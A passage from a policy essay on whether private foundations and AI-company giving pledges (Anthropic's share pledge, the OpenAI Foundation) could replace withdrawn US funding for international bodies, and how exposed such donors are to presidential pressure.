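The evidence that donors gain influence is stronger. The historian Tournès writes that the Rockefeller Foundation tried to manage international health policy jointly with the League, and that the two had different ideas of what health meant. The foundation went further with the International Studies Conference, a League-linked forum for research on world affairs. In 1937 it imposed its own choice of director against the advice of the head of the parent institute, and the conference turned from collective security to international trade. By 1939 the foundation provided nearly all of the conference's money.

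The climate secretariat now depends heavily on private donors for its voluntary funding. Four foundations supplied just over half of the $37 million it received for supplementary activities in the first eight months of 2026 (UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities*, 2026). In 2025, non-government donors gave 32% of all voluntary contributions (UNFCCC's *Voluntary contributions from Governments*).

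Voluntary money also tends to go to some kinds of work more than others. Over 2024 and 2025, a project to promote new climate solutions with businesses and others received 88% of its budget, while technical reviews of national reports received 31% of theirs (UNFCCC, 2026). Governments also gave much of this money, so foundations are not solely responsible for the imbalance. Defenders of private giving can fairly reply that an organisation with no money has little independence to lose. Multi-year gifts not tied to particular projects would answer more of the objection.

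Donors may also risk retaliation. In May 2025 the House voted to raise the tax on the investment income of the largest private foundations from 1.39% to 10%, though the Senate dropped the increase. That September a Justice Department official told prosecutors to draft plans to investigate George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Neither step was a response to donors replacing withdrawn US money, and the administration has apparently not punished Bloomberg for paying the climate secretariat. Federal law forbids a president from asking the tax authorities to audit a particular taxpayer. But fear of an investigation alone might lead a foundation's trustees to avoid a conspicuous gift.

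### Giving pledges by AI companies

AI benefit-sharing has so far cost far less than global health. The State Department planned to contribute $33 million to the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, less than a third of what PRO raised. Companies had promised most of the Partnership's money, but it stopped operating after the government lost interest. It probably needed an organiser more than it needed funds, and a foundation could pay for one.

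AI companies and their founders have promised much larger sums. ABC News reports that Anthropic has promised to put at least 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and that its founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, held a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It announced that it would spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

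| Pledge | Who decides | Whether foreigners benefit | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stock | The company set the pledge and has wide leeway in judging what benefits society | Its stated purpose covers all humanity, but that guarantees no country a share | Hard to reverse once a charity owns the shares |
| The founders' wealth | Each founder | Only if the founder chooses | A moral promise until each gift is complete |
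| OpenAI Foundation | Its board | Medical research could help everyone; an early grant round of about $40 million went to American nonprofits | Charity law ties the assets to its mission, but the board can change its spending plans |

American courts sometimes enforce a promise to give, usually when a particular charity has relied on it. A promise to give away most of a fortune names no charity, so probably nobody could sue if a founder changed their mind. A founder who wanted to be bound could transfer shares now to a foundation or a donor-advised fund. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants, but the donor cannot take the money back.

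At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported before Anthropic's share sale, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion. That is more than the roughly $63 billion the United States spent on official development aid in 2024, though Anthropic would give it only once. If the fund sold the shares and earned 4% a year on the proceeds, it could spend $3 billion a year indefinitely. That is about 5% of American aid in 2024, or about 90 times the State Department's planned contribution to the Partnership.

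The OpenAI Foundation still spends little relative to its wealth. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, its $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to meet. Most American private foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets annually, which would be $6.5 billion a year on a $130 billion holding.

These sums can change quickly until the shares are sold. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Anthropic's shares traded near their offer price of $83 before closing at $88.91. That difference of about 7% is worth some $5 billion on a gift of this size. A president could therefore shrink the fund indirectly, by attacking the company and lowering its share price. Selling the shares early and investing the proceeds in a broad range of assets would remove most of this risk.

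A fund linked to an AI company may also prefer projects that use the company's products. A foreign university might want its own chips but receive credits for Claude or ChatGPT, which would leave it dependent on the donor and on American export policy. Recipient countries would be safer if people independent of the company chose the grants and recipients could spend the money with any supplier.

### How far donor money would hold

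A president acting alone has no general power to stop Americans from giving money to lawful projects abroad. Private replacement funding for training, health research and other things that money can buy is therefore fairly secure from presidential interference. Donations of computing power are less secure, because the president can refuse an export licence for donated chips. The president can also impose sanctions on a recipient or threaten a donor's business. AI companies are more exposed to such threats than most donors because they need federal permission to sell abroad, and some want federal contracts.

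A president with majorities in Congress could make large gifts much more expensive. The House's 2025 proposal to tax foundations was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress could also restrict grants to foreign organisations, although donors would challenge a broad ban in court.

A president who defied the courts could freeze a donor's American accounts or prosecute its staff, and many donors would stop giving before that happened. Foreign donors would be harder to punish. The Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, gave the climate secretariat almost $6.2 million in 2026. Another government could also take over an abandoned AI programme, though if that government were China's, Washington would lose the influence it had hoped to gain from sharing.

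A donor can also stop giving without any pressure from a president. Bloomberg supported the climate secretariat through Trump's first term, kept giving under Biden and resumed replacing US government money in 2025. Bloomberg is now 84, and no foreign government can legally compel anyone to continue the payments.
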